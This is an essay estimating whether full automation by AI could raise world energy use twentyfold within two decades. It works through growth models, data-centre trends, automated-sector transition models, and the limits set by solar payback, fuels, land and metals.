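But an economy could take a very long time to reach that rate. The simple automated economy described earlier would start out growing by about 8% a year if people reinvested a fifth of output. It would grow by 20% a year only once its yearly output rose from 60% to about 125% of its capital, which would take more than a century if technology improved by 1% a year. Over two decades, growth would depend far more on how much people reinvest than on the long-run rate.

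Growth could speed up sooner if AI also improved technology much faster. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field helps researchers in others. The model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better technology makes research more productive, which improves technology further. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

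In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI fully automates software research but only 5% of work in other sectors. Growth still heads to infinity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over tasks fast enough. Economists who expect slow growth doubt that it will, so the result doesn't settle the argument with them. The result also concerns how fast technology and output could grow, and better software can raise output without requiring twenty times as many power stations.

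Neither Trammell and Korinek's work nor the abstract models can show how likely explosive growth is. Davidson estimates a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time to cause explosive growth this century and, if it does, a chance of more than one in three that it causes such growth, which gives an overall chance of more than 10%. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance over the same period at about even.

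Davidson's first number now looks low, because AI has improved so quickly since 2021. His second number is more useful here, and AI progress has changed it less. It depends on whether regulation, slow experiments, scarce materials or other bottlenecks would hold back an economy that no longer needed workers. Davidson thought there was a less than even chance that a bottleneck would prevent 30% growth, but said he had spent very little time on the question.

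Most economists have been more sceptical. Davidson cites a survey in which every expert thought it at least 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. But the survey didn't mention AI or the long-run acceleration in growth, and the experts rated their own expertise at only about 6 out of 10. Their answers are a sensible forecast if full automation doesn't happen, but weak evidence about how fast the economy would grow if it did.

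### Whether a tenfold rise is a precedent

Benjamin Jones disputes the argument that growth could rise tenfold because it has done so before. He objects that the ratio is misleading, since it depends on how slow growth once was. Growth has risen tenfold if it started at 0.3% and 100-fold if it started at 0.03%, and the ratio is infinite if it started at zero. It is much more certain that growth has risen by about three percentage points. That rise is a precedent for going from 3% to 6%, but not for going to 30%.

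Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same argument to dismiss 3% growth, which would have seemed absurdly fast at the time. He also suggested counting only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of the world economy, so that people couldn't choose an arbitrarily low starting point.

The reply shows that a growth rate can't be ruled out merely because it would break the record, but one successful example can't show that such jumps are common. Jones also accepted that 30% growth for a limited period, such as a decade, would be more plausible than sustained growth at that rate. A twentyfold rise would need only about eleven and a half years of 30% growth.

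### Energy's own record

Growth in energy use has also sped up over the long run. Before fossil fuels, people got nearly all their energy from food, animal feed and wood, so energy use probably grew at about the same rate as population. The population grew from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to about a billion in 1800, an average of only 0.05% a year. Since the mid-1880s, energy use has grown by an average of 2.2% a year.

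But the earlier table of growth rates shows that energy use grew fastest between 1950 and 1970 and has grown more slowly since. Population growth also peaked in that period and accounted for nearly half of the rise in energy use. This suggests that growth in energy use has stopped accelerating.

In those twenty years, energy use doubled about one and a quarter times, while a twentyfold rise needs more than four doublings. There have been about eleven separate twenty-year periods since 1800, and none came close to a twentyfold rise. A standard rule of thumb for events that have never happened would put the chance for the next period at 1 in 13, or about 8%. That is too high, because the rule doesn't account for how far short all eleven periods fell.

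Another method is to count how often growth has become ten times faster, which is slightly less than the speedup needed to go from 1.4% to 16% a year. By the GWP estimates above, a tenfold speedup has happened twice in 12,000 years. If such changes are equally likely in any year, the chance of one in the next twenty years is about 0.3%.

Bigger economies may produce changes faster, though, so counting doublings of output may make more sense than counting years. World output has doubled between 15 and 16 times since 10,000 BCE, or about eight times for each tenfold rise in the growth rate. At 3% growth a year, output would double slightly less than once more in the next twenty years, which implies about a 10% chance of another tenfold rise in that time.

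This second figure overstates the chance of a twentyfold rise in energy use. The last tenfold rise in the growth rate took about 500 years, and this one would have to be nearly complete within a few years. Energy use would also have to keep up with output. Before considering any arguments about AI, a prior of around 1% for the next twenty years seems fair, and anyone who thinks growth jumped only once could reasonably go lower.

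### How much full automation changes the prior

Full automation should change this estimate a lot. Growth has been steady since 1900, but over that period output couldn't produce more workers, so it is weak evidence about growth under full automation, when output could. The remaining evidence is a much older record, in which growth did speed up when output produced more workers, and the economic theories that explain why.

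History is much less informative about speed. Human populations take decades to double, and the old feedback loop took centuries to have large effects. An automated economy could double only as quickly as its factories can build more factories and robots, which we can't learn from ancient data. Even with b at 0.55, growth that started at 3% a year would take about 50 years to raise output twentyfold.

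Davidson puts the chance of 30% annual growth at one in three or more. A twentyfold rise in energy use over twenty years needs growth of only 16% a year, which makes it more likely, but that growth would have to last and to use energy, which makes it less likely. About one in three is therefore a reasonable starting estimate for the two decades after full automation, which should then be adjusted up or down for evidence about factories, bottlenecks and politics.

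The estimate for the next two decades from today has to be lower, because automation might come late or not at all. In 2021 Davidson saw the lack of any sign of acceleration in economic statistics as a reason to doubt that explosive growth would begin within about twenty years. If full automation is near, signs of it should appear in particular industries well before they appear in world totals.

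## From fast growth in one sector to growth of the whole economy

AI data centres are an obvious place to look for early signs of an industrial explosion. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record for power capacity at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If world energy use grew at that pace, it would rise twentyfold in about three and a half years.

Some industry is nearly always growing very fast, but the world economy as a whole is not. How much we can infer about the whole economy from the growth of data centres depends on why earlier booms stayed confined to one industry or country.

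### Booms that stayed local

The table compares four cases of very fast growth with the larger system around each of them.

| What grew | Growth a year | Total rise | The larger system |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military aircraft production, 1940–1944 | 100% | 16-fold | US economy: 15% a year |
| Chinese electricity generation, 2000–2010 | 12% | 3-fold | World electricity: about 3% a year |
| World solar generation, 2010–2025 | 34% | over 80-fold | World electricity: under 3% a year |
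| Power capacity of the largest AI data centre, since mid-2024 | 130% | about 6-fold | All data centres' electricity use: 17% in 2025 |

American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944. Nearly everything they needed already existed elsewhere in the economy. About one American worker in seven was unemployed in 1940, and millions of women took jobs during the war. Carmakers stopped producing civilian cars in early 1942 and switched their plants to making engines, tanks and bombers. By 1944 few idle workers were left, and the demand disappeared when the war ended.

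US energy use rose by only about 30% between 1940 and 1945. An economy can switch a car plant to making bombers, but it has no comparable stock of spare power stations. Wartime production is therefore good evidence that factories can change what they make very quickly, but only weak evidence that energy supply could grow as fast.

China is a better precedent for energy. It was already the world's second-largest electricity producer in 2000, and it roughly tripled its output over the next ten years, from about 1,400 to 4,200 terawatt-hours. It could do this because millions of people were leaving farms for factories, households and firms saved a very large share of their income, richer countries had already developed the technology, and foreigners bought the exports.

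Even twenty years of that boom would have raised electricity output only about tenfold, and the boom didn't last. The IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* puts growth in Chinese demand at 7.0% in 2024 and 5.1% in 2025. The IEA mentions trade barriers and weak consumer spending as part of the background to the latest slowdown. Over the longer run, China also had fewer farm workers left to move and less foreign technology left to adopt.

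Solar power has kept up fast growth for longer. Generation grew by about 50% a year in the first half of the 2010s and has grown by about 27% a year since. The industry relied on European subsidies, chipmakers' methods for purifying silicon, and Chinese factories that ran mostly on coal power. It also relies on electricity grids, and according to a foreword to the Energy Institute's review, grids and storage are not expanding as fast as generation. Still, solar generation rose by 30% in 2025, when solar already supplied 8.7% of the world's electricity. That is a reason not to assume that every fast-growing industry slows down while it is small.

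Growth in oil use did slow, but only after oil had become the world's main source of energy. In 1973 oil supplied 46% of the world's energy, and consumption had been growing by 7.8% a year. Then exporting countries raised their prices, and by 1980 crude oil cost ten times as much as in 1970, after adjusting for inflation. According to the Energy Institute, growth fell to 2.2% a year after the first price shock. Consumption fell after the second, in 1979, and took ten years to recover. At its old pace, oil use would have reached its 2025 level by the mid-1980s. Buyers depended on a few sellers, who could charge more even though the world had not run out of oil.

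### What data centres take from the rest of the economy

The data-centre boom relies on other industries more than any of these cases did. It needs chips, memory, turbines, transformers, builders and money, and most of the suppliers are growing much more slowly. The IEA reports that a shortage of the fast memory used with AI chips will probably last until at least the end of 2027. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and manufacturers are struggling to keep up.

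Companies building computing infrastructure are also starting to draw on outside money. Investment in this infrastructure reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, double its share before the boom, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On current trends, five of the biggest builders would together spend more on equipment and buildings in the third quarter of 2026 than their businesses brought in. They can borrow the difference, and Epoch AI concludes in another analysis that financing is unlikely to stop the build-out soon. But if the investment doubled every year and the US economy stayed the same size, the investment would reach 90% of GDP within six years. It can't keep doubling for long unless AI makes the economy much bigger or computing gets much cheaper to build.

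Growth in the size of the largest data centres may already be slowing. The largest site in November 2026, built for Anthropic and Amazon in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The largest one under construction, a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. If the largest site's capacity doubled every ten months, it would be about 3,600 megawatts by then. A bigger site could still be started and finished in time, since the fastest builders turn empty land into a working data centre in under two years.

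Announcements are a poor guide to what companies will build. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that the power demand of newly announced giant data centres doubled between 2024 and 2025. But Uptime expects companies to build only half of the proposed sites of more than 100 megawatts, and only half of those to reach their planned capacity. About a quarter of the planned power would then be in use.

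Records for single sites also exaggerate how fast the whole industry is growing, because companies can concentrate more of their equipment in one place. Total data centre electricity use grew by 12% a year in the five years to 2024, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, and by 17% in 2025.

### The arithmetic of shares

An industry's effect on total growth is its share of the total multiplied by its own growth rate. Data centres use about 0.3% of the world's primary energy, counting only the electricity itself, so if they doubled their consumption in a year, world energy use would rise by 0.3%. Solar power's 30% growth in 2025 added about 0.4% to the world's energy supply.

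But if an industry keeps growing faster than everything else, it eventually becomes most of the total. Suppose an industry starts with a share *s* of world energy use and doubles every *T* years, while the rest stays flat. The total reaches twenty times its starting level after

T × log₂(1 + 19/s)

years, where log₂ counts doublings. For data centres, with *s* at 0.0029, that is 12.7 doublings.

| Growth of data centres' electricity use | Years until the world uses 20 times as much energy |
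|---|---|
| Doubles every 10 months, like the largest site | 11 |
| Doubles every year | 13 |
| 50% a year, like AI-focused data centres in 2025 | 22 |
| Doubles every two years | 25 |
| 17% a year, like all data centres in 2025 | 56 |
| 14% a year, the IEA's forecast to 2030 | 65 |

The starting share makes little difference. If data centres used ten times as much energy today, they would need only 3.3 fewer doublings to reach the same level. The outcome depends mainly on how fast their energy use grows and for how long, and we can't tell from a few years of data how long the growth will last.

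World totals would also give little warning. If data centres' consumption doubled every year, world energy use would be only 9% higher after five years, a rise that could reasonably seem normal. World use would take more than eight years to double, but only about four more to reach twenty times its present level.

The same calculation for solar power gives a less extreme result. Solar panels produced about 10 exajoules of electricity in 2025. If their output grew 30% a year, it would reach 1,900 exajoules in twenty years, about three times the energy the world uses now. To reach 12,000 exajoules in that time, it would have to grow 43% a year. Solar power grew faster than that in the early 2010s, when it was a tiny industry.

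These calculations give a rate of growth but don't show who would want the energy. In the data-centre example, computing ends up using 95% of the world's energy. People might want that much computing if it did most of the world's work, but then the main reason to expect it would be automation, and the growth trend would add little evidence.

### Why earlier inventions left growth unchanged

Asterisk's debate between Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, and Tamay Besiroglu is largely about whether AI would repeat this pattern of local booms. They were arguing over whether income per person would grow at least ten times as fast as in the past, or about 20% a year, for at least a decade. Even at 20% a year, income per person would grow only about sixfold in ten years and would take more than sixteen years to grow twentyfold.

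Besiroglu pointed to the long-run acceleration in growth and to several East Asian economies that had grown by more than 10% a year while catching up with richer countries. Clancy accepted that this made another acceleration possible, but noted that few people attribute any of those episodes to a sudden influx of intelligence. Electricity, modern chemistry and computers each transformed daily life without any obvious change in US economic growth, which stayed at around 2% a year per person.

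I think the East Asian cases are weaker evidence than Besiroglu suggested. Those countries could adopt machines and methods that others had spent a century developing, and they could sell to customers elsewhere. The world as a whole can't do either. The cases still suggest that some societies can build and reorganise at that speed for a few decades.

Clancy used a simple model of invention to explain why US growth has been steady. In the model, inventing something requires many tasks, and each task takes 1% more work every year because the easy discoveries have already been made. Machines also automate 1% of the tasks each year, which frees people to help with the rest. The two effects cancel out, so growth stays constant even as machines do more of the tasks. Growth speeds up only if automation gets faster or machines take over every task.

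Besiroglu agreed with that conclusion but disagreed about how fast automation would go. He argued that each past machine replaced a small part of a job, and that factories had to make expensive changes elsewhere to use it. An AI that could do whatever a person does could take over many tasks at once with little reorganisation. Engineers also had to invent each earlier machine, while developers can improve AI partly by spending more on computing.

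He also thought growth could take off before automation was complete. If AI could do 75% of tasks, it might take ten times as many digital workers to match the effect of doubling the human workforce, but companies could create digital workers by the million.

Clancy replied that "a billion little bottlenecks" would slow growth. Crops need time to grow, rockets need testing, and many professions require a licence. No single obstacle would be decisive, but different industries would face different ones. Besiroglu suggested that researchers could save time by running many experiments at once, for example by launching dozens of rocket designs together instead of one a year. Clancy thought that was speculative. It would clearly work for some things, but a steelworks has to be built before it can supply steel for the next one.

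Clancy also argued that an industry that escaped the bottlenecks would shrink as a share of GDP because of Baumol's cost disease. Such an industry could still use most of the world's power if people kept buying more of what it made.

In a 2023 debate, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65% if AI could do the vast majority of human tasks, and Clancy put it at 10–20%. By the end, Besiroglu considered anything from 25% to 75% reasonable. If machines keep taking over human tasks at the 1.7% a year that Jones and Tonetti estimated for the past, people will still be doing about 70% of their present tasks in twenty years, and Clancy will probably be right. Full automation within that time would require a much faster pace than in the past.

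### When an industry stops needing what is scarce

The Industrial Revolution is the best-documented case of growth spreading from part of an economy to the whole. According to *Explosive growth from substitution*, towns and workshops in Britain grew between 1600 and 1800, but a shortage of land held them back. Land supplied food for workers, feed for horses and wood for fuel. Steam engines then made it possible to use coal for much of the work that had required land.

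The essay's evidence comes from a 2025 study by the economists Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, which finds that Britain's population, wages and capital stock all grew quickly after 1750. Under the old methods of production, that growth should have made land much scarcer and raised rents sharply. But rents stayed almost flat, so the economy must have come to depend less on land.

Labour may now limit growth as land did then. If so, the important measure is how much human work AI needs, including work in chip factories, in power stations and on building sites. The essay argues that AI would free economic growth from the limits of the workforce if it became most of the economy and its whole supply chain needed very little labour. Many people track AI's share of the economy, but the essay's author knows of no serious attempt to estimate how much labour the supply chain needs.

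Suppose, for illustration, that AI and all its suppliers employ 1% of the workforce. If they always needed the same amount of labour per unit of output, they could grow 100-fold before they employed everybody. Data centres would have to grow about 6,500-fold to raise world energy use twentyfold, so AI and its suppliers would have to cut the labour they need per unit by more than 98%.

The British example shows that growth can spread once an industry no longer needs a scarce input, but it gives little indication of how quickly this would happen with AI, since British factories still needed workers. Steam spread over many decades, and nineteenth-century Britain grew by only about 2% a year, which was fast for its time but far below what is now called explosive growth.

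### A small economy that builds itself

Most of the booms above slowed when they ran short of something from outside, such as idle workers, foreign technology or willing customers. An industry that made all its own inputs would avoid such shortages and could keep growing at its own pace even if the rest of the economy stagnated.

Binder thinks full automation would make this possible. In the second part of his essay series, he imagines investors who use part of GDP each year to build an automated sector. The sector reinvests everything it makes, so it grows at its self-reproduction rate, and it also receives new investment from outside every year. Its capital stock K changes according to

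dK/dt = g × K + f × Y

Here g is the self-reproduction rate, Y is today's GDP, which Binder treats as constant, and f is the fraction of GDP that goes into the sector. Starting from nothing, the sector matches today's whole economy after

ln(1 + g × k / f) / g

years, where k is the amount of capital needed for each unit of yearly output and ln is the natural logarithm. At that point total output has doubled.

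Binder caps f at 13% because that share of US GDP already goes into physical capital such as buildings and equipment. At that level, the economy would double in about five years. If investors put in only 0.1% of GDP, it would still double in about twelve years. Setting g to 0.6 and k to 3 roughly reproduces both results.

The size of the investment matters little because exponential growth soon makes up for a small start. In the United States, 0.1% of GDP is about $30 billion a year. The largest technology companies spent more than ten times that much on equipment and buildings in 2025. If Binder is right about how fast an automated sector could grow, a single large company could afford to start one.

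The growth rate matters far more. The next table extends the formula, with k = 3, to a twentyfold rise in total output. The table's figures are not Binder's.

| Growth rate of the automated sector | 13% of GDP invested | 1% of GDP | 0.1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 9 years | 14 years | 17 years |
| 0.3 | 16 years | 25 years | 32 years |
| 0.15 | 28 years | 45 years | 60 years |

At a growth rate of 0.6, even a tiny investment would be enough for a twentyfold rise within two decades of full automation. At 0.3, it would take a large one. At 0.15, even the largest would not produce that rise in time, because a small sector needs time to catch up with the rest of the economy. An economy that grew at 0.15 from the start would reach a twentyfold rise in twenty years.

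All of this depends on the sector being able to supply itself. If it has to buy even a little from the human economy and can't find a substitute, the human economy will eventually limit its growth. Suppose people are willing to sell it goods and services worth no more than 13% of today's GDP each year. To produce nineteen times today's GDP, the sector would have to spend less than 0.7 cents on outside supplies per dollar of output. If it had to spend 5 cents, it could grow much faster than its suppliers only until its output reached 2.6 times today's GDP.

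Binder's earlier limit, a 20-fold rise if people still do one task in twenty, is looser because it assumes every worker in the economy can move to the remaining tasks. Higher prices would probably draw more people into supplying the automated sector, and engineers would look for ways around whatever it lacked. But today's data centres buy nearly everything they use from companies with human workers, so they are nowhere near the demanding standard of 0.7 cents. Their growth so far is therefore weak evidence for an industrial explosion.

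### Rebuilding the US economy for growth

The small automated sector is a simplification, because a real economy would change many industries at once. So Binder also modelled the transition using US input-output tables with 71 sectors. Each sector's output is limited by its existing capital, and the sectors compete for new machines and buildings. The model holds consumption at today's level.

A planner then finds the fastest route to a much bigger economy. According to the turnpike theorem, the best route hardly depends on what the planner eventually wants to make. Whether the final aim is electricity or shoes, the planner should first build up the industries that let the economy grow fastest and switch to the desired product near the end.

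The US economy starts out badly suited to fast growth because it has many shops, offices and houses but makes relatively few machines and little raw metal. Machinery and metal production are so small compared with what fast growth needs that they could double within months, much as aircraft production did in the 1940s. Utilities, which supply electricity, gas and water, grow most slowly because they are already a large part of the economy and power stations need a lot of equipment.

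The table shows how many years utilities would take to reach each level after full automation. The last column is an extrapolation from Binder's results. In the first two rows, it assumes that utilities grow at the model's maximum rate after they reach eight times their present output. In the other rows, it assumes that each further doubling takes as long as the second.

| Assumptions | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times | 20 times (extrapolated) |
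|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present working hours, no growth in consumption | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 | about 9.5 |
| Round-the-clock work, no growth in consumption | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 | about 6 |
| Round-the-clock work, 50% of GDP invested, half-year construction delays | 4.3 | 6.6 | not given | about 12 |
| Round-the-clock work, 30% of GDP invested, half-year construction delays | 5.3 | 8.5 | not given | about 16 |

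The third row seems the most useful, since people would surely want some of the gains for themselves and construction takes time. On that row's assumptions, full automation would have to arrive within eight years for energy use to rise twentyfold within twenty years from now. On the fourth row's, it would have to arrive within four years. With 30% of GDP invested and construction delays of a year, utilities would take 6.7 years to double and more than ten to quadruple, and a twentyfold rise would probably take more than two decades.

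More saving helps only until investment reaches about 70% of GDP, because beyond that the industries that produce capital goods can't expand any faster. Tearing down unwanted buildings and reusing their parts doesn't help much either. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, but people are using most of it, and houses are of little use for making steel. Even under generous assumptions, recycling saves only a few months.

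Robots would not be the main obstacle in this model. With round-the-clock work, the economy would have about 20 million of them after four years and hundreds of millions after eight. Binder compares this with an Epoch AI study, which found that companies making robot parts could plausibly support production of 5–15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand suddenly soared, which has not happened. The two estimates are broadly compatible for the first few years.

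### What the transition model leaves out

Binder's figures are for the United States alone and assume that its imports and exports stay at their present level, with everything extra built at home. The United States uses 15.6% of the world's energy, so if it alone automated, its energy use would have to rise about 120-fold for the world total to rise twentyfold. That would take about 13 years instead of 9.5 in the table's first row, and about 18 instead of 12 in the third. So even explosive growth in just one large country could in principle be enough within two decades, but with much less time to spare.

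Other countries might change faster than the United States. China makes more than half of the world's steel and has far more manufacturing, so it would start closer to the mix of industries that grows fastest. Poor countries with little industry would start further away, though they could import machines. A world model would have to include trade in metals, fuel and equipment, and it could show faster or slower growth than the US model.

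The planner is a more serious problem, because it knows in advance how much every industry will need and never builds the wrong thing. Real investors would have to guess the next bottleneck, and a company that built a copper smelter too early could go bankrupt before anyone needed the copper. The oil shocks also show that a supplier can exploit everyone's dependence on it. High prices would attract investment to whatever was scarcest, so markets might follow roughly the same path as the planner, but they would probably take longer.

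Binder also starts counting from the point when robots and AI can already do every job in every industry. But the first robot factories would have to be built before there were robots to staff the others, and builders would still be learning to use the robots. Binder acknowledges both delays, and also notes that the economy might already have shifted towards robots and heavy industry by the time automation was complete, which would shorten the transition. The current boom in data centres and power equipment is a small step in that direction.

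Gradual automation could give companies time to build the mines, grids and machine factories that the model's planner has to build from scratch. But it could also leave a few jobs that robots still couldn't do, so the automated sector would have to keep buying from the human economy. Sudden automation would avoid the long wait for the last few tasks to be automated, but the economy would start with the wrong factories. In the model, utilities need at least 2.4 years to double, even with round-the-clock work, no construction delays and no rise in living standards.

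## Whether the Earth could supply and absorb that much energy

Binder's model of the transition to an automated economy includes only what industries buy from one another. Supplying 380 terawatts would also require fuel or sunlight, land and metals, and nearly all of that energy would end up as heat.

Sunlight is by far the largest source. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate that the Earth intercepts about 5.5 million exajoules of sunlight a year, more than 450 times the 12,000 exajoules that a twentyfold rise would require. Covering the planet with solar platforms about as efficient as today's best laboratory cells would supply roughly a thousand times the energy people now use. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate that solar power on Earth could supply about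 3,000 times present use. That would require capturing a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet, so the estimate is best read as an upper limit.

### How fast a power supply can rebuild itself

The energy payback time of a power source is how long it must run to produce the energy used to build it. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 units of energy to make and produces 50 units a year, so its payback time is two years. Even if the owners spend all its output on making more panels, each old panel can provide energy for only half a new one every year. In general, the growth rate g and the payback time T, in years, obey

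g ≤ 1 / T

A twentyfold rise over twenty years needs a growth rate of 0.15 a year. Payback would rule this out only if it took longer than 6.7 years.

Today's solar farms do much better than that. In the fourth part of the essay series, Binder models a US economy that runs entirely on electricity from present-day solar panels. The panels take about 1.6 years to generate the energy used to build them, counting the whole supply chain, so the power supply can grow at a rate of at most 0.64 a year. The economy also has to expand its mines and factories, which limits its overall growth rate to 0.48 a year. At that rate, it would double every 17 months.

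At a growth rate of only 0.15 a year, building more power supply would take about a quarter of the electricity. Solar power does slow the economy's growth, though. In the same model, the limit is 1.15 a year with today's mix of energy sources, and it would be about 1.5 if energy were free, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

Binder also designs a solar power system meant to copy itself as quickly as possible. The panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots unroll on the ground and staple down. It lasts one year instead of the usual twenty-five. Including batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line, building the system takes about 0.9 megajoules per watt delivered. Each watt supplies 0.086 megajoules a day, so the system delivers as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. Nearly two-thirds of the construction energy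 goes into cables, converters and pylons.

Binder estimates that the power system could double every 16 days, counting the factories that make all this and the time it takes to build them. If the factories needed as much equipment as today's and there were no delays, doubling would take about a month.

Several parts of the design don't yet exist at the necessary scale. The film relies on two stacked layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal. Laboratories have reached 28% efficiency with such cells, but manufacturers don't yet make them in large quantities. The batteries need a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours, far less than a year (8,760 hours). The coating that keeps out moisture needs a faster process than makers of flexible electronics now use. The design also assumes that robots are plentiful.

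These gaps make the 16-day figure very uncertain, but a twentyfold rise within twenty years doesn't depend on it. The payback time could be 200 times Binder's ten days and still be short enough. For an economy growing at 16%, ordinary panels that last for decades would also probably make more sense than a film that wears out in a year, because at 380 terawatts robots would have to replace nearly a billion tonnes of film every year.

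### How far fuel could go

Coal, oil and gas could supply the first part of a twentyfold rise, but burning enough for the whole of it would do enormous damage to the climate. Nachtrieb and Smith give a formula for the total energy a growing world uses over t years:

(D / r) × (e^(rt) − 1)

Here D is present annual energy use, r is the growth rate and t is the number of years. If D is 600 exajoules, r is 0.15 and t is 20, total use over the period is about 76,000 exajoules, or 127 years of use at the present rate. More than half of that falls in the last five years.

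The next table uses Nachtrieb and Smith's figures for the world's resources, which include deposits that companies can't yet mine at a profit. The last column shows how long each fuel would last if it alone supplied twenty times today's energy use.

| Fuel | Resources (exajoules) | Years at 12,000 exajoules a year |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 578,000 | 48 |
| Oil | 33,400 | 2.8 |
| Gas | 27,400 | 2.3 |
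| Uranium, in today's kinds of reactor | 5,600 | 0.5 |

Oil and gas together would run out before the twenty years were over. The oil figure may also be too high. It corresponds to about 6 trillion barrels, while Binder counts only 1.5 trillion that companies could still recover with current technology. Binder estimates that 1.5 trillion barrels would be enough to build a second economy the size of today's, but not one five times as large. A reader pointed out that factories can turn coal or gas into oil. Companies already do this commercially, though on a much smaller scale.

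That leaves coal, but only about a twentieth of the coal in the table counts as proved reserves, and mines would have to go deeper to reach much of the rest. Binder estimates that mining coal for an economy ten times as large would take about four times as much equipment per tonne. That would be a heavy burden, but it wouldn't make the growth impossible.

The climate is a much bigger obstacle. Burning 76,000 exajoules of coal would release about 7,200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, nearly 190 times what the world now emits from fossil fuels in a year. Climate scientists' central estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes warms the world by 0.45°C, so this would add about 3°C to the roughly 1.4°C of warming so far. If the world first used up the oil and gas, which release less carbon dioxide for the same energy, the extra warming would be about 2.5°C. If the world then kept burning 12,000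 exajoules of coal a year, it would warm by another half a degree every year.

The first two doublings would do far less damage because they would use much less energy, about 12,000 exajoules over about nine years. That would add about half a degree of warming even if all the energy came from coal. So a shortage of solar panels at the start needn't stop an industrial explosion, as long as solar or nuclear power takes over within about a decade.

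Nuclear power could avoid the carbon emissions, and uranium would last much longer in reactors that produce new fuel as they run. But Binder doubts that nuclear power could grow fast enough, because large plants take a long time to build. The oceans contain enough deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, for fusion to supply 12,000 exajoules a year for more than a billion years, but nobody has yet built a commercial fusion plant.

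### How much land solar power would take

At a sunny site, sunlight averages about 200 watts per square metre over day and night. Binder's panels would turn 25% of it into electricity and lose a fifth of that to heat, dust and other causes, leaving 40 watts per square metre. Supplying 380 terawatts would take 9.5 million square kilometres of panels, slightly more than the area of the Sahara.

Today's solar farms produce only about 10 watts per square metre of site, because they have gaps between the rows of panels and many are in places with less sun. At that output, 380 terawatts would take 38 million square kilometres, more than the area of Africa.

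Replacing fuel with electricity would reduce the total energy needed. A petrol engine loses most of its fuel's energy as heat, while an electric motor wastes very little. In modelling an electric economy, Binder assumes that one unit of electricity can replace three units of fuel. The world generates about 115 exajoules of electricity a year and burns roughly 370 exajoules of fuel outside power stations. At that ratio, about 240 exajoules of electricity a year could do everything that 600 exajoules of primary energy does now. Twenty times as much activity would then need about 150 terawatts.

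| Average output of the site | Land for 380 terawatts | Land for 150 terawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 watts per square metre | 9.5 million km² (6% of all land) | 3.8 million km² (3%) |
| 10 watts per square metre | 38 million km² (26%) | 15 million km² (10%) |

The three-to-one ratio is reasonable for cars and heating houses with heat pumps, but too high for many industrial furnaces, so the true figure is probably between the two columns. In official statistics, an economy that did twenty times as much with 150 terawatts of solar electricity would have raised its energy use only eightfold.

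About a third of the world's land is desert. To reach 380 terawatts, Binder's panels would have to cover about a fifth of that area, and solar farms like today's would have to cover about three-quarters. Companies have also put panels on floating platforms, mostly in calm water such as reservoirs. One analyst estimates that this adds 10–15% or more to the cost, and platforms on the open sea would cost even more.

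There is enough land for the solar panels, but installing them in time would be very hard. If energy use grew at a steady rate, the world would have to add about 53 terawatts in the twentieth year. Even if panels produced 40 watts per square metre, that would require 1.3 million square kilometres of new panels that year, about the area of Peru. They would add around 700 times as much electricity as the solar panels installed worldwide in 2025.

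### Whether there is enough metal

Binder lists how much of each scarce element the fast-growing solar design would need at several sizes. The table scales those amounts to 380 terawatts and compares them with world reserves, the deposits that companies could mine profitably today.

| Element | Needed (million tonnes) | Reserves (million tonnes) | Needed as a share of reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
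| Iron | 10,000 | 87,000 | 12% |
| Copper | 340 | 980 | 34% |
| Nickel | 98 | 140 | 70% |
| Tin | 4.7 | 6.0 | 78% |
| Iodine | 35 | 6.3 | 550% |
| Caesium | 1.2 | under 0.2 | over 600% |

The perovskite layers contain iodine and caesium, which would both run short at around 65 terawatts, three to four times today's total energy use. Seawater contains far more iodine than the panels would need, though extracting it would cost more. Caesium is harder to replace, but Binder thinks a design without it should be possible. Ordinary silicon panels need neither element, but most use silver for their electrical contacts, so manufacturers would have to switch to another metal such as copper.

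Copper would be a bigger problem for the rest of the economy than for the power system. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of it, and nearly all of that is still in use. Twenty times as much would be 16 billion tonnes, but geologists estimate the world's total resources, including undiscovered deposits, at 5 to 6 billion.

Copper would also get much harder to mine. The average ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% now. When the copper content halves, miners have to dig up and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of metal. Binder expects an economy ten times as large as today's to mine ore with about 0.15% copper, which would take 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne of metal. Below about 0.1%, copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

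Long before that point, manufacturers would probably switch to aluminium, which makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust. To carry the same current, an aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one but weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors with aluminium windings are about 30% bigger, which is acceptable for most industrial uses.

Binder estimates that poorer ores would lower the economy's self-reproduction rate by only about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings, from a starting rate of 0.79. This seems plausible, because a growing industrial economy mostly needs iron, and even tenfold production would raise the equipment needed to mine it by at most 40%. The estimate is less certain for rare metals with special uses. A reader who looked into gold and silver found that getting today's output from common rock would cost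 more than the whole economy produces, and electronics depend on gold. Mining companies don't have to use common rock yet, but they would have to sooner if energy use rose twentyfold.

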